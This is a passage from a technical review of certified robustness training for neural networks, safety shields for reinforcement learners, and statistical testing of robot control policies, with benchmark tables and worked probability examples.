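To fix this, they added the squared widths of the boxes at every layer to the loss. Both problem runs then made steady progress. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, verified error after 100 epochs was more than 20 percentage points lower than with plain IBP. The final results were mostly similar, so the main benefits were speed and stability.

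In 2021, Shi, Wang and colleagues shortened the schedule further with three changes. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes and uses them. First, the initial weights are small enough that the boxes do not explode from layer to layer. Second, batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, comes before every ReLU. Third, an extra loss term penalises growing boxes and an imbalance between units that are always on and units that are always off. The term's weight is proportional to 1 − ε/ε_target, so the term fades out as ε reaches the target.

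Smaller initial weights do not make the bounds tighter in Mao and colleagues' sense, because the true box and the IBP box shrink by the same factor, so the tightening has to come from training. Shorter schedules are not always better. When Kaulen and colleagues searched over schedule lengths, plain IBP did best with more ordinary training at the start and a slower rise in ε than earlier studies had used.

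### What convergence theory covers

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that if ε is small enough and the hidden layer is wide enough, then with high probability IBP training reaches a point where IBP certifies every training image. They prove this for a two-layer ReLU network with random initial weights, two classes, and gradient descent with infinitely small steps on the first layer.

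For realistic data, the limit is probably far below any ε of practical interest, because one of its terms shrinks with the cube of the number of training images and with the 2.5th power of the number of pixels. Above the limit, the theorem gives no guarantee for any width. Training could still succeed there, but it failed in the paper's experiments, in which a network had to tell handwritten twos from fives. At ε = 0.04, even 80,000 hidden units left the training error far from zero. At larger values, the error was near 50%, about the same as guessing.

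Wang and colleagues kept ε fixed in both the theorem and the experiments. Their results are consistent with the practice of starting with a small ε, but do not show that a network that has converged at one ε will continue to converge as ε rises. The researchers leave the effect of the ε schedule to future work.

### Why the schedule does not build up a guarantee

Raising ε resembles the general loop but lacks its check. When ε passes 2/255 while rising to 8/255, IBP may be able to certify many training images at 2/255. The algorithm does not record which images can be certified or test whether they still can be later, and the next update may make any of them impossible to certify at 2/255.

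The guarantee comes from a verifier that checks the network on each test image after training. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no change up to ε alters the answer. Each proof covers only one image and the box around it. A new photo requires another run of the verifier, and certified accuracy only estimates how likely that run is to produce a proof.

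A proof that a network withstands changes of up to 8/255 to an image also covers changes of up to 2/255, because the smaller box of allowed changes lies inside the larger one. The share of certified images can still fall as the target rises, since training for larger changes produces a different network. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, certify 65.08% of CIFAR-10 test images with a network trained for 2/255 and 35.84% with one trained for 8/255.

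The second network would have lower certified accuracy even at the smaller radius, because it classifies only 53.69% of unchanged images correctly and certified accuracy at any radius cannot exceed that. A user who cares only about changes up to 2/255 would therefore lose at least 11 percentage points of certified accuracy by choosing the network trained for 8/255.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

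Newer methods relax or modify IBP training. CROWN-IBP combines IBP with tighter linear bounds. SABR propagates only a small box around a harmful input change found by a PGD search, and MTL-IBP mixes the worst-case loss with the loss on such changes. In SABR and MTL-IBP, the training loss is no longer an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't prove that the classifier is robust. The final certificates are as strong as before because a separate verifier, such as α,β-CROWN, produces them.

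All these methods have settings that trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, and most papers report a single setting for each method. Kaulen and colleagues argue that this makes comparisons unreliable, because one method may look better only because its authors tuned it more carefully or chose a different balance. They ran 300 automated trials for each method and benchmark, and kept every setting that no other setting beat on both measures. The table compares some of these settings with results from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark that had already tuned the methods systematically. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy, on CIFAR-10.

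| ε | Method | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.71% / 35.34% | 56.06% / 34.26% |
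| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |

CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, gained almost 9 points of ordinary accuracy and nearly 4 points of certified accuracy at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in the older methods to the gradual shift from ordinary to worst-case loss, which later studies had dropped as unnecessary. SABR and MTL-IBP still give the best trade-offs at 2/255. At 8/255, each of the four methods has settings among the best, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. Gowal and colleagues reached 32.04% certified accuracy at this radius in 2018, and the best result for ReLU networks has risen by less than 4 points in the eight years since.

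AD-CERT, a method from Melis and colleagues, illustrates the problem with single settings. It trains a network to match the outputs of a robust "teacher" network and adds an IBP loss. It had the highest certified accuracy for ReLU networks in every comparison in the paper, which used CTBench figures where available. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of photos in 200 classes, it certifies 28.19% at 1/255, against 27.73% for MTL-IBP. But MTL-IBP reached 30.67%, with about the same ordinary accuracy, after Kaulen and colleagues tuned it. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT leads the tuned methods by about half a point at either radius, roughly as much as results can vary between random seeds.

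Even these figures are probably too high. Researchers in this field commonly tune on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to keep the results comparable. When they tuned on separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse. Part of that drop may be due to having fewer images to train on, since the separate images were taken from the training set.

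### Whether the lost accuracy is inherent

The teacher networks in Melis and colleagues' study show how much accuracy a network can lose when it is trained to be certifiable. They come from adversarial training, which trains on the most harmful changes a search can find and gives no proof of robustness. The teacher for 8/255 has an ordinary accuracy of 73.55%, about 20 points higher than the certified network with the same architecture. It also withstands a strong set of attacks on 41.99% of images, compared with 36.69% for the certified network. But the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images it tried on the teacher in 1,000 seconds each.

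Mao and colleagues argue that tight interval bounds inevitably restrict what a network can compute. In a two-layer linear network, IBP is exact only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. The first cat-and-dog network breaks this rule, because x₁ adds 2 to the margin through the cat score and subtracts 1 through the dog score. In a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, the rule allows only 19 of the 100 signs that link inputs to outputs to be chosen freely.

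Their measurements on CIFAR-10 support this. For input changes of up to 2/255, a small network had 81.2% accuracy and a tightness of 0.001 after adversarial training, 75.6% and 0.182 after SABR, and 63.0% and 0.803 after plain IBP. Yet SABR certified 57.7% of images and IBP only 51.3%, so very tight bounds reduced accuracy and weren't needed for certification. A good verifier can make up for some looseness in the bounds after training.

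That option is mostly unavailable at 8/255, where SABR's tightness rose to 0.950 and it certified about as many images as IBP. Two methods with much looser bounds certified only 27 to 28% of images. Their ordinary accuracy was also only 51 to 52%, which suggests that tight bounds are not the only reason for the loss of accuracy at this radius.

De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, found a similar pattern across several kinds of bounds. In most tasks, certified training did worse than adversarial training both on unchanged images and under attack. On CIFAR-10, the gaps reached 25 and 15 points respectively, and they widened as ε grew. The researchers link this to ReLU units that may be on or off within the box, since bounds are loosest for those units and a larger box leaves more units in that state.

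There is also evidence that poor tuning explains part of the gap. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, report that with shallower networks and longer schedules, networks trained with plain IBP withstood attacks on CIFAR-10 at large radii better than those trained with a strong form of adversarial training. Certified training therefore does not always make a network easier to attack. However, this result does not show that ordinary accuracy recovers.

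In 2021, plain IBP reached an ordinary accuracy of 48.94% at 8/255, about 25 points below Melis and colleagues' teacher. When Kaulen and colleagues re-evaluated IBP with better tuning, it reached 52.59% with almost the same certified accuracy, which closed roughly a seventh of the gap. Most of the loss at 8/255 therefore seems to come from the methods themselves. Tuning matters more at 2/255, especially for CROWN-IBP.

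SortNet, an architecture whose output can never change by more than its input does, certifies 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, well above any of the ReLU networks. Its ordinary accuracy is 54.84%, about the same as theirs.

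## A shield that loosens as it learns the environment

A reinforcement learner on a real machine can do damage during training because it learns which actions are dangerous partly by trying them. A shield can limit this damage without changing the learner, and it can start strict and permit more actions as data arrive.

### Blocking actions before they cause harm

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning. One of its examples is a hot water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the level is too low,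 the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3. Between these limits, the learner can look for the valve pattern that uses the least energy.

A computer finds such limits by treating control as a game against the environment. The shield permits an action only if the controller can still avoid every unsafe state afterward, whatever the environment does. This guarantee holds throughout training, from the first step, for any learner. In a driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. The main drawback, according to Alshiekh and colleagues, is that somebody has to supply a model of when actions are unsafe.

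Absolute safety is too much to ask when chance plays a part. If a robot can slip on any tile, a shield that tolerates no risk would have to block nearly everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, extended shields to Markov decision processes, where a shield can accept a small risk. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible:

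risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r(s′).

Here r(s′) is the lowest risk that any behaviour can achieve from the next state s′ over the remaining steps. If an action leads to a state with a 1% risk 90% of the time and to one with a 30% risk 10% of the time, its risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%, so a shield with a 5% limit would permit it. If no action is within the limit, the shield permits only the least risky ones. Pranger and Könighofer's software adds such shields to standard learning programs with a few lines of code, but the user must still provide the transition probabilities.

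### Turning counts into a shield

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) removes that last requirement. The engineer has to know which states each action can lead to (the graph of the MDP), but not the probabilities. For example, they may know that a robot can slip into a neighbouring cell without knowing how often it does. While the agent learns, the algorithm counts what happens after each action in each state, and turns the counts into a range for each probability. An MDP with ranges in place of exact probabilities is called an interval MDP. A program called a model checker then calculates each action's risk under the worst probabilities that the ranges allow.

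Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action with a risk between 10% and 30% in an application that tolerates 20%. One way to get such a range comes from Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, who put a margin of

η = √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

on either side of an estimated probability, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action and δ is the accepted chance that the range misses the true value. Suppose the action either causes an accident at once or does no harm. With δ = 5% and made-up counts, the range might narrow like this:

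| Times tried | Accidents | Range for the risk | Shield with a 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 | 37 | 10.0–30.0% | Blocks the action |
| 500 | 85 | 10.9–23.1% | Blocks the action |
| 1,000 | 155 | 11.2–19.8% | Permits the action |

The environment is the same in all three rows, so the shield loosens only because the agent has learned more about it. As with the pendulum, a guarantee for the whole model needs joint confidence in all the ranges, which takes more data. If a model has 4,000 uncertain transitions and the total error probability can be at most 10%, each range gets a δ of 0.0025%. The margin in the last row then grows to 7.5 percentage points, and the shield still blocks the action.

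Uncertainty also compounds over several steps. Suppose an action has a 10 to 30% chance of taking a robot to a ledge, and even the safest move from there has a 20 to 40% chance of ending in a fall. The risk of a fall is then between 2% and 12%. A cautious shield, which Brorholt and colleagues call robust, uses the 12% figure. An optimistic shield uses the 2% figure and permits the action until the data show that it is too risky.

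The default shield is robust. It looks 100 steps ahead and permits actions with a worst-case risk of at most 5%. If no action meets that limit, it permits all actions whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's. The algorithm rebuilds the shield after every 1,000 episodes, and the learner trains under the new version.

### Why a cautious shield starves itself of data

At the start, there are no counts and almost every action looks dangerous. A robust shield blocks an action with a wide range just as it blocks one known to be risky. If the agent never takes the action, the range never narrows, so the shield may block a safe action forever. Brorholt and colleagues saw this happen in practice.

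The pendulum method avoided this problem because a Gaussian process uses measurements from some states to estimate what happens in nearby ones. An interval MDP estimates each state-action pair separately, so a thousand safe steps in one cell don't improve the shield's estimates for the next cell. The shield therefore cannot unblock an action using only data from permitted actions.

The remedy is to let the agent ignore the shield when it explores at random. At each step, the agent has a 5% chance of picking at random from all actions, including blocked ones. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agent stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route. That route was good enough in some environments, but in two others the agent missed better routes.

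This remedy gives up part of the protection. Because the agent has a 5% chance of ignoring the shield at each step, it makes an average of five unshielded choices in a 100-step episode, and more than 99% of such episodes include at least one. Many of these choices will be harmless, but the risk seems hard to accept where a single wrong action is fatal.

A cautious shield can also make the agent less safe. The agent visits profitable routes often, so their ranges narrow and they come to look safer than routes it has hardly tried. In a task where an aircraft must avoid another, the shield kept the agent on an imperfect route of this kind. An optimistic shield lets the agent explore more states until experience shows they are dangerous.

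### Results in five environments

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations of their method in five simulated environments with between 202 and 2,000 states, and repeated each run 100 times. They compared it with an unshielded learner that received penalties for accidents and an "oracle" shield built from the true probabilities. A model checker computed the risk of each final policy from the true probabilities, rather than estimating it from test episodes.

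The crossroads environment offers two roads, each 100 steps long. One is safe, and the other pays more reward but may end in an accident. The unshielded learner chose the riskier road, and 40.1% of its final policy's episodes were unsafe. The default shield reduced unsafe episodes to 0%, but the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

In the gravity environment, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may drag it in. The unshielded policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. The default shield cut this to about 4%, slightly below the oracle's 4.5%, but it earned a reward of 8.3 while the oracle earned 19.9. Because it didn't know the probabilities, the agent earned less than half the reward it could have had at about the same risk.

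The number of steps that the shield looks ahead had a large effect in both environments:

| Lookahead in steps | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.2 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0% | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2 |

In crossroads, a lookahead of 75 steps was no better than having no shield. If the danger were spread evenly along the road, its total would pass 5% after about ten steps, well within the lookahead, so most of it presumably lies near the end. By the time it comes within the lookahead, the agent is already on the road and has no safe action left. Any finite-horizon proof has this weakness. To avoid it here, the designer would have to know in advance how many steps can separate an action from the danger it leads to.

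In Gravity, looking further ahead makes the shield stricter because the same 5% limit has to cover more steps. The slack in the ranges probably also adds up over the steps, much as the boxes of reachable states grew too wide over long horizons. At a horizon of 200 steps, the agent is quite safe but achieves almost nothing.

Updating the shield more often sometimes made results worse. When the algorithm rebuilt the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, the share of unsafe episodes in the aircraft task rose from 7.0% to 12.9%. In another task, where an ant has to get past a predator, the reward fell from 6.1 to −10.7. Each new shield changes which actions are available, so the agent in effect faces a new environment and has to adapt. Early shields are also based on little data, which may commit the agent to a poor route. But in a third task, with holes to avoid, frequent updates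 raised the reward from about 58 to 79, so no single schedule was best.

### What the shield still guarantees during training

With the default settings, the method gives no formal bound on the risk at any stage of training. Random exploration bypasses the shield, and in the first 1,000 episodes the shield mostly uses its fallback rule because no action meets the 5% limit. In the aircraft task, the shield kept using the fallback rule for most of training, and 8.3% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe.

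The default ranges are also too narrow to support a guarantee. They come from an estimator called linearly updating intervals, which starts with a prior range and treats it as if it were worth a few observations, between 5 and 10 in these experiments. Suppose the prior range for an accident is 10 to 30% and the agent has 15 accidents in 100 tries. The new range is

(10 × 0.1 + 15)/110 to (10 × 0.3 + 15)/110,

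or 14.5 to 16.4%. Galesloot and colleagues' formula with δ = 5% gives 1.4 to 28.6% for the same data. The first range is much narrower than the random variation in 100 tries. If the true risk were 22%, a shield with a 20% limit would wrongly permit the action after 100 tries more than a quarter of the time. The ranges do converge to the true probabilities as the number of tries goes to infinity, but that is little help to an agent that is learning now.

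Brorholt and colleagues also tested ranges with a finite-sample guarantee, which contain all the true probabilities with 90% confidence. These needed more data, and sometimes never became narrow enough for the shield to permit actions under its normal rule. The 90% confidence applies to one set of data, so a guarantee for all of training would also have to divide the allowed error probability among the rebuilds.

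Even then, the shield would guarantee only that when it permits an action under its normal rule, there is some way to continue with a risk of at most 5% over the next 100 steps. It would not guarantee that the agent will continue that way.

In practice the shield did better than this suggests. In most environments, the agent had about as many accidents during training as it did under the oracle shield. This is useful evidence for similar tasks, but it was measured in simulation, and an engineer who doesn't know the true probabilities could not repeat the comparison on a real system.

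Galesloot and colleagues avoid the conflict between caution and collecting data by not letting the agent explore. They build the shield and train the policy from the same fixed set of recorded behaviour, so their confidence statement applies to a single model. Someone still has to collect the records safely, and the shield can loosen only in the parts of the environment that the recorded behaviour visited.

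### How small permitted risks add up

Both methods evaluate each action by the risk from that moment on, without counting the risks the agent has already taken. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows why this does not limit the total risk.

Their example has three states in a row. In each of the first two, the agent can move on safely or take an action with a 10% chance of an accident. In the third, a 10% chance of an accident is unavoidable. Suppose the total risk must not exceed 20%. In the first state, the risky action followed by the safest behaviour has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%, so a shield that checks each action separately permits it. The same calculation gives 19% in the second state, so the shield permits the risky action again. An agent that takes both risky actions has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. If the row had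 ten states, the total could reach 65% without the shield blocking any action.

Keeping a running total of the risk taken so far is not enough, because the shield observes only one course of events, while a probability covers all of them. Imagine that a coin toss sends the agent to room A or room B. Each room has a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit on the total risk is 50%. An agent that would choose the fatal action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but an agent that would choose it in both dies for certain. When the agent chooses the fatal action in room A, the shield has no information about what it would have done in room B. If the shield blocks the choice, it may interfere with an acceptable agent. If it permits the fatal action in both rooms, it is unsafe. Heck and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that no shield can both keep the total risk within such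 a limit and leave every safe agent alone.

Their solution is to start with a shield that permits only the safest actions and enlarge it during training. After each episode, the algorithm considers the choices that the agent proposed, one at a time, each together with the history before it. It adds a choice only if the highest total risk that any agent could reach under the enlarged shield is within the limit. This follows the general loop, including its check, and it gives a guarantee during training because every shield in the sequence keeps the total risk within the limit whatever the agent does.

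The shield must wait until the episode ends to update. In the coin example, a shield that updated immediately could accept the reckless choice in room A because it doesn't yet permit the one in room B. If the coin had landed the other way, it would have accepted the reckless choice in room B for the same reason. Each updated shield is safe by itself, but the resulting agent is reckless in both rooms.

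Heck and colleagues compared these shields with one that limits the added risk of each action separately. In a power-management task with a total risk limit of 1%, the per-action shield allowed every choice, and the agent's risk was 47.9%. The growing shield kept the risk at about 1%. In a drone delivery task with a risk limit of 20%, a shield that permits only the safest actions allowed 20.7% of one agent's choices, while the growing shield allowed 53.8% at a risk of about 16%.

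However, the calculation assumes that the transition probabilities are fully known, the assumption that Brorholt and colleagues set out to remove. Heck and colleagues suggest that their shields could be combined with a learned model if the model came with a guarantee of its accuracy. Such a guarantee requires wide ranges, which would probably make the combined shield slow to loosen.

### Proving safety once for all values of the unknowns

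An engineer who knows the form of the equations, but not some of the numbers in them, can learn a few numbers instead of thousands of probabilities. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the example of a train that must stop before a certain point. The driver commands an acceleration u, but the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. If B is the strongest braking command, θ is at least θ_low and φ is at most φ_high, then the train can always brake at a rate of at least

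b = θ_low B − φ_high.

A train moving at speed v needs a distance of at most v²/(2b) to stop, where b is the lower limit on its braking deceleration. The shield permits an acceleration only if the train could still stop in time after the next control cycle. The engineer proves once that this rule is safe for all possible values of the limits, using the same program logic as Teuber and colleagues. While the train runs, the shield only has to insert the latest values.

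Suppose the train travels at 30 metres per second and B is 1 metre per second squared. With θ_low = 0.6 and φ_high = 0.1, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.5 and the train needs up to 900 metres. If measurements improve the limits to 0.85 and 0.05, the rate is 0.8 and the distance falls to about 560 metres, so the train can keep its speed for longer. The framework also requires a proof that better limits never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. The shields that Brorholt and colleagues rebuild lack this property, so an update can block actions that the previous shield permitted.

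Measurements are noisy, so each new limit has a small chance of being wrong. The method deducts this chance from a fixed error budget. With a budget of 10⁻⁷ per episode, the agent could update its limits ten times at an error of 10⁻⁸ each. Once the budget is used up, the limits stop changing, but the agent can keep acting safely under them. If the model's assumptions are true, the probability of any safety violation in the whole episode is at most the budget, whereas the per-action limits did not bound this total risk.

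Such small error probabilities require wide margins. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of σ, an error probability of 10⁻⁸ requires a margin of 5.6σ for a single measurement, or 0.56σ for the average of 100. The agent can learn when to use its budget and which measurements to average, but it must make these choices without seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could discard the unfavourable ones and make the limits look better than they are. For similar reasons, it cannot reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

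Feng and colleagues tested the method in four case studies, one of them with two settings. The fixed shield in the table uses only the limits known at the start.

| Task | Unshielded: return | Unshielded: crashes in training | Fixed shield: return | Adaptive shield: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 111 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on varied tracks, steeper changes or less noise | 10.0 | 103 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
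| Train on varied tracks, gentler changes or more noise | 9.5 | 94 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 3.9 | 326 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 6.7 | 987 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Neither shield allowed any crashes during or after training. The adaptive shield recovered more than half of the return lost with the fixed shield, and nearly all of it in the aircraft task. In the task with a train on one track, the error budget was 10⁻³ for all of training. In the other tasks, the agent started each episode with new limits and a new error budget of 10⁻⁷. For the varied tracks, the total risk over 4,000 full-length episodes is at most 0.04%.

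Caution interferes with learning much less here. The train can measure θ and φ on any stretch of track, even while braking, and the result applies everywhere. On a track with unknown slopes, each measurement also narrows the possible slopes at nearby positions, because there is a limit on how quickly the slope can change. The robot at night has to look for information, but it can do so safely. It learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. With the fixed shield, it could never establish where crossing was safe, which explains the return of −5.0.

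An expert must first write down equations that are true of the real system, describe the sensor noise correctly and prove that the control rule works. The method also needs a control rule that is sure to work once the limits are right, such as braking in time. Brorholt and colleagues' slipping agents often have no such rule. When every available action carries some chance of an accident, this kind of proof cannot identify a safe action, so a shield has to work with probabilities.

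## Widening a robot's operating range with statistical tests

A simulator can run thousands of random tests on a robot's controller before it is used on hardware. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, use such tests to decide when to expand a neural policy's region of starting states. They tried the method on a cartpole, with four state dimensions, and a quadrotor, with twelve. Li and colleagues resorted to sampled trajectories when formal proof failed on their 12-dimensional quadrotor, whereas Curcio and colleagues use sampling by design and state the confidence of the result.

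### Growing an ellipsoid one axis at a time

Curcio and colleagues start with a linear approximation of the robot. They compute a linear controller together with a quadratic Lyapunov function V, and take the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 as the initial safe set. The Lyapunov argument proves that the linear controller is safe there if the linear model is right. The proof doesn't cover the neural policy, which has to pass a separate test.

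The tests consist of scenarios. A scenario is a starting state, drawn uniformly from the region, plus a sequence of disturbances. Training uses an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to the network's weights, simulates each changed network, and moves the weights toward the changes that worked best. After the policy passes on the first region, each stage goes as follows:

1. Lengthen one axis of the ellipsoid.
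2. Train the policy on a limited set of scenarios, concentrating on those where it does worst.
3. Test it on newly drawn scenarios. A run fails if the policy breaks a safety limit or its total reward falls below a promised minimum.
4. If any run fails, add the failed scenarios to the training set, retrain, and restart the test from zero.
5. If a policy passes, accept it along with the larger region and go on to the next axis. If training finds no policy that passes, restore the last verified policy and lock the axis at its last successful length.

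The algorithm stops when it has locked every axis. It follows the full general loop, with a statistical test in place of a proof. The locking is greedy, so it may lock an axis that a later policy could have handled. Curcio and colleagues also note that large steps may rule out directions that smaller steps would have made possible.

The final region had 6.14 times the volume of the first for the cartpole and 224 times for the quadrotor, equivalent to about 1.57 times the length per axis in both cases. Four policies trained with deep reinforcement learning failed the same test even on the original regions, where they broke safety limits in 2.6% to 48% of scenarios.

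### What a passed test proves

Suppose a policy fails in a share ε of scenarios. The chance that it gets through n independent scenarios without a failure is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For this to be at most δ, the test needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the test requires 299 failure-free runs. Curcio and colleagues set both to 1%, which requires at least 459. They don't report how many runs their tests took, but *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026), which introduced the underlying train-and-test method, reported well over 1,000 consecutive successes per certificate at the same settings. The formula doesn't include the number of state dimensions, so a quadrotor needs no more test runs than a cartpole.

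The certificate guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that a scenario drawn from the sampling distribution leads to failure with probability at most ε. The failures may all come from one corner of the region, where the policy fails every time. The certificate also covers only runs of the tested length.

The test's confidence describes how rarely a bad policy passes, not the chance that a policy which passed is good. If 10 of 100 candidates never fail and the other 90 fail in 1% of scenarios, a 299-run test passes all 10 good candidates and, on average, 4.5 of the others, so 31% of the policies that pass are bad. This matters for a growing region because, toward the end, most attempts are at expansions that no policy can handle, so most candidates are bad.

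### Failed attempts use up the error budget

If ten candidates each fail in 1% of scenarios and each takes a 299-run test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Allowing each test an error of 0.5% keeps the total error at 5%. Each test then needs 528 failure-free runs, and all ten together need at most 5,280 runs instead of 2,990.

The budget has to cover every test, including the repeats in step 4 and the failed attempts that lock the axes. Nobody deploys a rejected policy, but each test is another chance for a bad policy to pass. Someone who keeps retraining and testing policies with a 1% failure rate is more likely than not to have one pass within 14 attempts.

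An algorithm that doesn't know in advance how many tests it will run can give each new test a smaller share. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) considers halving the share each time, which keeps the total within the budget for any number of tests. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, build on shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which shrink more slowly. For a failure limit of 1% and a total error of 5%, the required numbers of failure-free runs are:

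| How the 5% is divided | 1st test | 10th test | 100th test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not divided (no overall guarantee) | 299 | 299 | 299 |
| Equally among ten tests | 528 | 528 | – |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 368 | 988 | 7,195 |
| 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, … | 368 | 766 | 1,216 |

Longer tests also reject more good policies. A policy that fails in only 0.1% of scenarios passes a 299-run test 74% of the time and a 528-run test 59% of the time.

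Tangri and Calliess recover part of the error budget by transferring a test's share to the next test whenever a candidate passes. If the candidate was safe, the test could not have made the error that the budget limits, which is passing an unsafe candidate. If the candidate was unsafe, the guarantee had already failed, and later errors can't make it fail again. A rejected candidate may well have been unsafe, so its test may have risked that error, and its share can't be reused.

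Curcio and colleagues don't describe a limit on the total error probability across stages, so their 99% confidence applies to each test separately. They may have had a large margin anyway. If each test required 1,000 failure-free runs, a policy with a 1% failure rate would have a 0.0043% chance of passing it, and about 230 tests could be run while keeping the total error probability within 1%.

### New scenarios after every retraining

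Dividing the error doesn't help if the test scenarios stay the same. Suppose a policy fails 3 of 299 scenarios, trains on those 3 and then passes all 299. The formula no longer applies, because it assumes the policy was made without using the test scenarios. The pass shows mainly that the training worked on three known cases. Curcio and colleagues avoid this problem by adding the failures to the training set and drawing new scenarios for the next test.

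New tests are easy to draw in a simulator but can be hard to get elsewhere. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that modify themselves and check every change on the same benchmark. Its method, REUSE, tells the system only whether each change was accepted, and then corrects for every possible sequence of decisions. With one candidate per round, three acceptances in nine rounds can happen in 84 different orders. The tenth candidate depends on the test data only through this order, so the tenth test is valid if its share of the error is divided by 84. A failed scenario reveals far more than a yes or no, so this correction would not work for a robot policy that trains on its own test failures.

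In 30 runs with 2,000 test examples, a system that accepted the best-scoring change made 75 false acceptances, about a fifth of the total, while REUSE made none. Dividing the budget evenly on the same reused examples also led to no false acceptances, but it was so strict that the system improved by 2.35 percentage points instead of 7.02. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that a crude correction limits improvement than that reuse does harm.

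### How a larger region can hide a worse result

When the quadrotor's region has grown 224-fold, the original region makes up 0.45% of it. A policy that failed from every state in the original region, and nowhere else, would have a failure rate of 0.45%, well within the 1% limit. For the cartpole, the original region makes up 16% of the final one, so the failure rate within the original region could rise to 6% without exceeding the overall limit.

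A 1,000-run test would probably catch a policy that failed from everywhere in the quadrotor's original region, since four or five runs would start there. But a policy that failed from only a tenth of that region would still pass the test 64% of the time.

Such a failure is less likely than the arithmetic alone implies. The original region surrounds the target, and successful runs from farther out end there, so a policy that handled the region badly would tend to fail on those runs too. The certificate doesn't rule out the failure, but a separate test of the original region would, though it would use another share of the error budget. Curcio and colleagues checked the original regions and report no violations, which is the right check if they ran it on the final policies.

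### Training between two boundaries

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) estimates how often a policy fails instead of requiring it to pass. From 1,000 trajectories of a trained policy, Prashant and Easwaran fit two boundaries around the states that appear safe, one strict and one generous. States between the two are doubtful, so they train the policy further from starting states that tend to lead there, then recompute the bounds.

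With a confidence parameter of 0.001, the bounds on the probability of a violation fell from 21–48% to 10–15% for a cartpole and from 11–41% to 9–18% for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Ordinary training for the same number of episodes gave bounds of 21–43% for the cartpole and 20–45% for Ant, so choosing the starting states helped.

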